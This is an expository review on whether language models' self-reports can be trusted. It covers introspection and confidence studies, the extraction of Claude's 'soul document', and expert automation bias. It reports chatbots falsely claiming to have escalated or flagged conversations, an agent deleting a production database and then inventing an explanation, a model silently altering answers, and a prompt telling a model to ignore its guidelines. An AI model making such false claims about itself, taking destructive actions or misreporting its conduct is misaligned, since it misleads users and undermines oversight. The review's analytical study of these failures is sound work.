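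Ferrara's largest set of comparisons, 11,216 pairs, gave a d′ of 0.004 and an AUROC of 0.5007, both close to chance. Models can score this way by giving nearly the same answers in altered and sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B said that something had changed in 95% of altered runs and 90% of shams. A test with only altered runs would have scored Mistral as 95% accurate.

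The models' activations contained information about the changes, but without special training, the models' reports did not reflect it. A simple classifier reading the activations at the altered layer could tell altered runs from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. After Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes, it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams.

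Qwen always answered "no", but its confidence in that answer partly reflected whether the run had been altered. Its confidence averaged 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on altered runs, an AUROC of 0.647. A second model, GLM-4-9B, scored 0.587 on how well its confidence predicted whether its report was correct. These were the two highest of eight results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting them, so he treats the GLM result as only suggestive.

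Gemma detected 39% of injections and these eight models detected none, probably more because of the type of alteration than because of model size. Ferrara mostly scaled, blanked or replaced activations, whereas concept injection adds a pattern that means something to the model. Lindsey also found that meaningless random vectors were harder to detect, with Opus 4.1 noticing only 9 in 100 even at high strength. Size may contribute, since Ferrara's largest model is about half as big as Gemma 3 27B, but some small models can locate an injected concept. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, which Ferrara also tested, identified the right position 69% of the time for the concepts that the study classed as introspective and 21% for the rest. The injection teams also searched for the layer and strength at which their models did best. The two sets of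 results are compatible if models can sometimes notice one particular kind of disturbance but cannot observe their own computation in general.

### Two opposite results on stated confidence

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other on whether a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If it were, a user could trust the self-reports the model sounded sure of.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four small models how confident they were in their answers. The models were usually more confident in fabrications than in correct answers (AUROC 0.28 to 0.36). In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 give a confidence with each answer to a trivia question. Both models' confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones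 almost perfectly (AUROC 0.956 and 0.937).

The two sets of questions were very different. Mason and Anand designed half of their 200 questions to provoke fabrication. These had no correct answer because they concerned invented people, fictional diseases, fake citations or future events. The trivia questions all had real answers, and the models got more than 90% of them right. A model that has only partly learned a boxer's name may have some internal sign of doubt to draw on, while a question about an invented but plausible syndrome may produce no such sign, since any fluent continuation fits.

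The models also differed, since Mason and Anand's had 4 to 8 billion parameters and Sonnet 5 is a much stronger commercial system. Scoring may also have contributed. The right response to the impossible questions was to decline, so any refusals given with low confidence would have counted as low-confidence correct answers and lowered the AUC. Meyer and colleagues had only 99 usable questions and eight or nine errors per model, so their figures could shift a lot with a larger sample. No one can tell how much each difference matters until both sets of models are tested on both sets of questions.

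Even in the favourable study, rewording the request for a confidence score while holding the answer fixed moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Asking again was also a poor check, because DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three fresh attempts. This is a problem for anyone who, like Chad Nicholls, tests a chatbot's claim by asking whether it is sure.

Neither study asked the models about themselves. But "has this conversation gone to a reviewer?" is more like a question about an invented syndrome than like trivia, because the model has nothing to remember. Mason and Anand's result is therefore the more relevant one for oversight claims, although it comes from weak models. (How people respond to stated confidence is a separate matter, which later experiments address.)

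### Explaining and predicting decisions

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, proposed the word *exoplanation* for what a model produces when a user asks it to explain an answer. The "exo" marks the statement as coming from outside the process it describes. He argues that the explanation comes from another run of the same text predictor. If the second run has no access to the facts about how the first answer arose, the explanation can reflect them only by luck.

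His main example is two New York lawyers, experts in their own domain, who filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases, which the lawyers could have searched themselves.

Sarkar's claim that models cannot explain themselves now looks too strong. Lindsey found a case where a model draws on stored results from earlier in the conversation. He forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the forced word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards had no such effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier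 state, so it was not an exoplanation in Sarkar's sense.

Claude also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The same reply can therefore contain a claim with some grounding ("I meant it") and an invented explanation. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" can be read the same way. Even if something in its activations did distinguish the deletion from a routine step, the agent could still have invented the word "panicked".

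Evidence on a model's general habits is better. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that compared how much weight two models said they gave to different factors with the weights implied by their actual choices. In areas where the models had no special training, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. These are well above zero, but the stated weights account for only about a fifth of the variation in the real ones. Training on accurate examples raised both correlations to about 0.7. However, the experiment measured stable tendencies across many decisions, not whether a model can explain a single decision, such as why an agent deleted a database.

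Models can also predict some of their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that it had information the records lacked. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the model could do this more simply, by working out the answer it would give and then describing that answer. This method would work well for forecasting but would not help much with explaining past decisions, since rerunning a decision doesn't reveal what caused it the first time.

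Other results are evidence against self-knowledge even here. Song and colleagues compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences, and found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage. A model isn't introspecting if its reports describe similar models as accurately as they describe the model itself.

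Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained classifiers to read four states, such as interest and focus, from the activations of eight models, then asked the models to rate those states from 0 to 9. Both this question and a neutral one about the length of the last reply shifted the readings by about three standard deviations. Where ratings and readings were reliably linked, readings from before the question explained 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with nearly 14% for readings from after it. The ratings did respond when the researchers changed the states directly, so they depended at least partly on those states. But they mostly described the model's state after the question, which makes them little use to someone who wants to know its state before. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, did no better.

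### The soul document

Rejecting all of a model's statements about itself would also lead to mistakes. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". The section was part of a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's values and Anthropic's view of its own position. The document was not in the system prompt. The output implied that the model could reproduce a text Anthropic had never published, but Weiss knew that recent Claude models often invented parts of their prompts.

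Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only change was one dropped parenthetical. Willison (2025) writes in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that he saw the text but held off writing about it because it was unconfirmed. Then Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, said publicly that it was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* also reported her confirmation. In January 2026 Anthropic published a full version under the name "constitution", which Willison (2026) covers in *Claude's new constitution*. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens, far longer than Weiss's text, so Askell's statement remains the best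 evidence for how accurate his extraction was.

Weiss's ten repetitions were strong evidence that the model had memorised something, because a model improvising 14,000 tokens would be very unlikely to produce the same ones each time. They couldn't establish where the text came from or what Anthropic had used it for, and only Anthropic could settle that. The model also didn't need introspection to produce the document, because it had learned the text in training and recited it, as it might recite a famous poem.

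### Which kinds of self-report have support

A model's claims about *which model or backend is in use* have support when the company has put that fact into training or the prompt. The soul document shows that this can include facts the public doesn't know. There is no good evidence that a model can sense its backend directly. The nearest test concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes Song and colleagues' finding that a model's report of its own temperature follows the style of the text it has written rather than the actual setting. Another model reading the same text guesses the temperature just as well.

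*Oversight claims* have the weakest support. None of these experiments asked a model whether a classifer had flagged its conversation or a person would read it, and a review queue on another server may leave no trace in the model's activations. A proof by Mason and Anand shows why fluency can't make up for that missing information. If a model receives the same input whether or not a reviewer has the conversation, it must answer "yes" with the same probability in both cases. To be right at least 90% of the time in each, it would have to say "yes" with probability at least 0.9 and "no" with probability at least 0.9, which is impossible because the two can't add up to more than 1. The model can still avoid misleading anyone by saying that it can't tell.

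The evidence partly supports trusting what models report about their *reasons for an answer*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that models can access facts about themselves that outsiders can't infer from their behaviour, but only on certain tasks and under favourable conditions. The evidence is best for reports of general tendencies. Explanations of a particular decision deserve much less trust, and their vivid details deserve the least. This could change, since *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that training can make some internal reports accurate. However, users can't tell whether a given product has had such training.

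Tool results, not introspection, support a model's reports of its *past actions*. Models often add that they meant to do what they did, and the forced-word experiment is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

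## Theories of why technical knowledge may not protect

Steven Adler knew more about ChatGPT than almost any of its users, but when it falsely claimed to have escalated a conversation, he still wondered whether it had. Several theories could explain why, based on how people listen to each other, the confidence that comes with expertise, or the difficulty of checking a claim when the evidence is on a company's servers. Researchers developed most of these theories to answer other questions, and nobody appears to have tested them against each other on engineers judging claims about a backend. Such a test is possible because the theories make different predictions.

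### Believing people by default

Philosophers call any statement that someone offers as true *testimony*, from a witness's evidence to a stranger's directions. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. In Tyler Burge's modern version, a hearer may accept an intelligible statement unless there are stronger reasons not to.

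Timothy Levine, who studies lying, has built a psychological theory on a similar idea. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he writes that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then they don't even consider doubting. He thinks this habit is sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication would hardly work without it.

An apparent motive to lie or a conflict with known facts can trigger suspicion. A chatbot that invents a review has no obvious motive, and the user knows nothing about the review queue that would contradict the claim. If Levine is right, expertise may not help, because an engineer who doesn't start to doubt has no reason to go over what she knows about system prompts and logs. Disbelief also takes deliberate effort, according to *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, and someone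 whose production database has just vanished may have little attention to spare.

The best-known evidence for automatic belief is weaker than it looks. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then a signal that the sentence was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. But Sperber, Clément and colleagues point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that a sentence about a Monishna has no consequences for anyone if it is false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. An engineer usually cares a great deal whether a database can be recovered, so automatic acceptance should be weakest when the most is at stake.

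Sperber and colleagues think that people constantly monitor what they hear, mostly without noticing, much as pedestrians in a crowd avoid colliding. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe another alternative to believing by default, in which people with no useful cues make an educated guess based on how honest most communication is. The default of believing others may also not hold online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

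If belief by default is the main cause, a warning should reduce belief even if it adds no evidence about the claim itself, and experts should improve much more than novices because they have knowledge to use once they start doubting. The warning might still do less than hoped, since in Levine's first experiment on deception, people he had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) also explains that he expects careful thought to improve accuracy only when a message's content contains clues to whether it is true. A claim about a rollback feature can contain such clues for a programmer, but "A reviewer has this conversation" contains very few for anyone.

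Adler himself fits this theory poorly, because he doubted the claim from the start.

### Authority about one's own mind

People are more readily believed when they talk about themselves. If a colleague says she intends to leave at five, others presume she is right, but they would not presume the same if she told them what somebody else intends. "First Person Authority", an essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson first published in 1984, discusses this presumption. It can be wrong, since people lie and deceive themselves, but anyone who rejects what she says about her own intention needs a reason.

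The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes first-person authority as applying to what people say about their own mental states. The colleague has no special authority on whether the IT department has flagged her email, even though the email is hers. So even if a model had a mind exactly like a person's, first-person authority wouldn't cover its claims about routers, logs and reviewers.

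The difference between a chatbot's report about itself and a person's is easy to miss because both use the same grammar. "I've escalated this conversation" has the same form as "I've decided to leave at five", and a person who said either would normally know whether it was true. If people are extending this first-person authority to chatbots, they should believe "I have flagged this conversation" more readily than "the system has flagged this conversation", all else being equal. Neither the expertise theories nor the effort of checking gives a reason to expect this difference.

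Statements about a model's own reasons or intentions are closer to what first-person authority properly covers, but here too the usual grounds for it may be missing. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counts a self-report as evidence of the state it describes only if the "I" refers to the system that produces the words and the words depend on that state, as in Lindsey's grounding condition. A remark about the weather, for example, is evidence about the weather because the weather is part of why the speaker made it. People's self-reports usually meet both conditions.

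Šekrst tested small open models whose training data are public. When asked whether it was conscious, one of them denied it in 23 of 25 replies. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25, with riverside walks and birdsong. Its denials came largely from a small set of training dialogues that somebody had chosen, so Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation. The largest of these models has 1.4 billion parameters, and the experiments in the last section found some dependence on internal states in much larger ones. But Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, included frontier models and found that their predictions of their own behaviour were no better than their answers about AI agents in general.

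Also, nobody in the conversation is accountable for the claim. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners are alert to falsehood. A support engineer who invents an escalation risks her reputation and perhaps her job. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing." The model learned from the sentences of people who took responsibility for them, but it doesn't take on that responsibility.

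*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects to dismissing everything AI models say about themselves. It argues that people who rely on AI systems for information about history or medicine need a principled reason to treat statements about inner states differently. On this view, such statements deserve fair evaluation, though not necessarily high confidence. That seems right, but there is a principled reason to treat claims about the backend differently, because a model can learn medicine from its training data but not what happened to the current conversation.

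Some developers may see a chatbot as a kind of person. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) suggests that fluency, human-like cues and financial interest might lead technically trained users to think a chatbot is conscious, but it presents this as a hypothetical and has no data on how common such cases are.

### Feeling like an expert

Other theories locate the problem in expertise itself. In Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, people claimed to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call *overclaiming*. One hundred participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", according to the Association for Psychological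 Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

The researchers warned 49 participants that some terms on a list would be fictitious, but those who rated their own knowledge highly were still more likely to claim to know the fictitious ones. To test whether feeling expert was a cause, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz, some a hard one and some none. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed familiarity with more places that don't exist.

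These experiments measured how expert people *felt*, though they are often taken as evidence that experts are gullible. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, examined real knowledge. It combined 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and included an experiment that manipulated expertise. People who knew more overclaimed less. The protection was modest, but it was greatest among people who considered themselves experts, who need it most. Knowledgeable people also judged the terms more automatically, while others tended to deliberate, which may have given them a false sense of familiarity.

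Anyone applying research on overclaiming to AI has to decide what counts as knowledge of the topic. A developer may know a programming language thoroughly, know in outline how language models work, and know nothing about how OpenAI routes flagged conversations. She could easily feel like an expert in all three. Overclaiming also involves what people say about their own knowledge ("I know that term"), so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence of whether they believe a chatbot.

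### Overrating one's explanations

Knowing a term is easier than knowing how the thing it names works. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment step by step.

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
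2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. For four of the items, they wrote out a full causal explanation, with every step connected to the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Their initial overestimate, called the *illusion of explanatory depth*, was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this may be partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing what happens inside it. A developer who sends a model thousands of requests a day knows very well how to operate it, and so may overestimate how well they understand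 its workings.

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, had people judge how well they could explain various topics and then explain them. The more educated participants judged themselves accurately on topics they knew from everyday familiarity, but overrated themselves on topics close to what they had formally studied. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people not noticing how much detail they have forgotten. Someone who once worked on a moderation pipeline could likewise overrate their understanding of it, and the pipeline may also have changed since.

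A simple experiment could test whether this is why engineers believe false self-reports. Half of them would write down, step by step, how information about a flag would have reached the model's context window from the classifier, and then all of them would rate how likely the model's claim about the flag is to be true. Those who tried to write out the steps should believe the claim less. An easy quiz on how transformers work should have the opposite effect, because it would make people feel more expert without teaching them anything.

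However, people under this illusion are unlikely to think experts know things they don't, according to *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*. This implies that an overconfident engineer would defer less to a chatbot. The illusion can therefore explain belief only when the claim agrees with what the engineer already thinks, whereas the default theory also allows for people accepting surprising claims.

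### Claims in the right vocabulary

A model may tell engineers things that agree with what they already think. Language models learned from technical writing, so they can describe a nonexistent alert in the terms that real incident teams use. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, for example, that his conversation had triggered a critical alert. A novice would have no technical knowledge to judge this claim by, but an engineer would recognise the pattern, since companies do have alerts, severity levels and people who review conversations.

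Sperber and colleagues suggest how this could mislead people. Nobody can check a new statement against everything they know, so people check it against the few beliefs they need to understand it. "Critical alert" would bring to mind beliefs about monitoring systems, and the claim fits those. People may never recall that the chatbot has no way of seeing the monitoring system, which would count against the claim. The invented financial terms are a rough parallel, since "annualized" and "credit" are both real words used in banking.

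Researchers could test this theory by showing experts and novices the same false claim in correct engineering language and in plain or garbled language. If the theory is right, the correct language should raise belief more among experts than among novices. Experts should also reject the garbled version more often than novices do, but be misled more often by the correctly worded one.

The evidence so far is indirect and mixed. Atir and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that real knowledge makes people somewhat better at spotting invented terms in their own field, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the idea implies. Adler said he wondered because the claims were so adamant, and didn't mention their vocabulary. The idea is worth testing, but it isn't an established explanation.

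### When the evidence is on someone else's servers

Experts may also be acting rationally when they accept a model's claim without checking it. Checking takes time, and it's worth doing only if the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs that time. Expertise usually makes checking faster. A programmer can test a claim about a rollback, as Jason Lemkin did, but expertise hardly helps with checking a claim about a review queue.

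The closest experimental evidence concerns feedback, which lets people check a model's answers without effort. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the early conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. With feedback on the correct answers, people followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without feedback, they followed the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, though Jones and colleagues consider the two equally persuasive.

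The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, not experts, and the questions were chosen because people find them hard. But an engineer reading an oversight claim is permanently in the same position as the no-feedback group, because she never sees the truth about the review queue. Someone could use a chatbot for years without learning whether such claims are ever right.

Making claims easier to check should therefore reduce false belief, even when the wording, the person's expertise and the chatbot's manner stay the same. A public log of human reviews would allow a natural experiment to test this. But the difficulty of checking alone explains only why a false belief lasts. A person who can't check could stay undecided, so something else has to explain why people lean towards belief. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to start high and fell only with evidence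 of mistakes, which suggests that people believe by default and keep believing because they get no feedback.

### How much a claim should change a belief

All these theories describe how people come to believe. Probability theory gives a standard for how far they should:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Odds* are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The *prior odds* are the odds before the model's statement, and the *posterior odds* are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that the model outputs "flagged" if the chat was flagged, divided by the chance that it outputs "flagged" if the chat was not.

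Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of chats like this one get flagged. The prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204. A model with no access to the flag is equally likely to say "flagged" whether or not the chat was flagged. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whether the model says "flagged" in 1% of chats or 90%, and the probability that this chat was flagged stays at 2%. Mason and Anand proved that a model must answer alike when its inputs are alike, so the listener learns nothing about the flag from this model's answer.

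Now suppose that the model has a tool that reads the log, and that its answer is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a flag. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the posterior odds are 0.0204 × 19, or about 0.39, so the probability that a reported flag is real is about 28%. Of 10,000 chats, 200 have a flag, and the model correctly reports 190 of them. It also wrongly reports a flag in 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490. Only 190 of its 680 reports are true, far fewer than 95%, because flags are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false reports than true ones.

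The same calculation applies to a reassuring answer. An answer of "not flagged" lowers the probability of a flag from 2% to about 0.1% if the model can read the logs, but leaves it at 2% if the model cannot.

Both models can write equally well whether or not there is a flag, so fluency changes neither figure. Detail would count as evidence only if it appeared more often in true reports than in false ones. It often does when people write the reports, since a system administrator who quotes an alert number has probably looked at the alert. An engineer who has spent years reading colleagues' incident reports may have learned a likelihood ratio that was roughly right for colleagues and then applied it to a chatbot.

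A model without access to the flags can look more informative than it is, because a chat's topic can affect both whether the chat is flagged and what the model says. A chat about weapons is more likely to be flagged and may also be more likely to make a model say "flagged", so the statements and the flags would correlate over many chats. But the user already knows the topic, and once she has adjusted her prior for it, the model's statement gives her no further evidence about whether the chat was flagged.

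### What experts know that others don't

The calculation also suggests why experts should do better. They know better how often companies flag conversations, and they know to ask whether the model has a tool for reading the log, which determines whether the ratio is 1 or 19. A novice might start with a prior of 50% and assume the chatbot saw what happened. This is a serious objection to any theory in which expertise backfires, and it is supported by Atir and colleagues' finding that real knowledge protects people and by Adler's early suspicion of the claim.

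His remaining doubt was also reasonable, but it should have been small. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that the company has quietly added a log-reading tool with the 95% accuracy above, and that without the tool the model says "flagged" in 5% of chats, whether or not there is a flag. The chance of hearing "flagged" is then 14% if there is a flag and 5% if there isn't. This ratio of 2.8 raises the 2% prior to a little over 5%. If models without access say "flagged" half the time, as they might when a distressed user keeps asking, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and the probability barely changes.

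An expert can estimate part of this without access to the servers. She can open a hundred new chats on harmless subjects, which are unlikely to have been flagged, and ask in each whether the chat has been flagged. If 30 of the answers are yes, and a false yes is at least as likely in the chat that worries her, the likelihood ratio there can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. With a 2% prior, a yes in that chat would justify a probability of at most about 6% that it was flagged, however convincing the answer sounds.

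## Trials of experts given wrong automated advice

Researchers have tested how pilots, radiologists and dermatologists respond when automated systems that are usually right give them wrong advice. None of the systems was describing itself. But unlike the case reports, these experiments can help show whether expertise reduces automation bias, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong and could count how many people followed it.

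### Two ways an automated aid can mislead

Aviation research in the 1990s introduced the basic distinction between *commission errors* and *omission errors*. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it.

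*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a study in which pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew scenarios where they could miss problems the automation did not report or follow its wrong advice. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though the researchers found this only in a post hoc analysis. When describing their decisions, pilots tended to remember expected signals that had never appeared, so confabulation is not unique to language models.

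*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a related experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

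Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them did so every time. On average they underestimated its accuracy, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid still helped overall, with students who had it responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

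Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other instruments, or they may look but give the automated message more weight. Expertise could help with either problem, but in different ways, since a pilot's skill at reading gauges is useful only if she looks at them.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices. They thought attention was central and linked the bias to *complacency*, in which people doing several tasks at once stop monitoring the automated one.

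Both kinds of error can also occur in conversations with a chatbot. A user who believes a chatbot's false claim, "I have escalated this conversation," makes a commission error. AI researchers were at risk of omission errors when Anthropic's Fable 5 altered some answers without notice. They had no equivalent of the gauges that the students could consult.

### How much experience helps

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

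| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half of the images. An observer who saw only the cases with correct suggestions could not have told which radiologists could catch the system's mistakes.

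*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an even larger effect of training, from a simulation with 20 junior and more senior radiology residents. The senior residents' odds of automation bias were 0.09 times those of the juniors. The true effect could be much smaller because the sample was so small, and the residents judged written descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves.

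Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts on a more routine task, estimating the percentage of cells in a tissue image that are tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but it also led them to replace correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other branches of medicine. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

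More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. This makes it hard to pick out reliable checkers by how sure they seem, because an expert who has just accepted bad advice may feel very sure.

Since percentages can move by degrees, the team could also examine how far the experts shifted towards the advice. A common measure is

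weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while general practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way. In a statistical model of the pathologists' final answers, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as their own first estimate. Giving the AI this much weight can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than either, but it is a mistake when the AI is much worse than the expert or has no information.

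Steven Adler made a partial shift of this kind when he went from disbelieving ChatGPT's escalation claim to being unsure about it. A trial that recorded only "believed" or "didn't believe" would have missed the change.

### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues devised to distinguish gullible experts from those who sensibly take advice that happens to be wrong, which can't be done by counting errors alone.

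- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept their own answer.

Someone who copied every AI answer would score 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, while ignoring all advice would reverse those scores. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

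The trial involved 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after their residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model and passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They read the passages CORA cited, marked whether each one supported its answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation hadn't mentioned that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

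Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. In total, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and relative self-reliance was 64.6% (31 of 48). Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were selective about the AI's advice and did not simply defer to it.

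The physicians may even have been too cautious. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so a physician who copied it every time would on average have scored higher than the 82.6% that physicians achieved with its help. The questions favoured CORA, since the researchers used only those for which it had rated its retrieved evidence sufficient, but physicians still lost accuracy when they rejected its correct advice.

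The trial also shows why studies are hard to compare. In 17 cases, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one, either CORA's or another. That is 35% of the 48 cases in which they could have made this mistake, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. A rate such as the pathologists' 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts were right when the AI was wrong. The 35% is more useful for judging oversight, because human checks are meant to catch the machine's errors.

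### The effect of citations

The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

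When physicians who are right receive wrong advice, they lose about 8 of every 100 correct answers if no citation seems to support the advice, and about 65 if one does. These estimates are rough because the groups are so small, but the study's 95% confidence intervals are still far apart, at 0 to 21 lost answers without apparent support and 47 to 83 with it.

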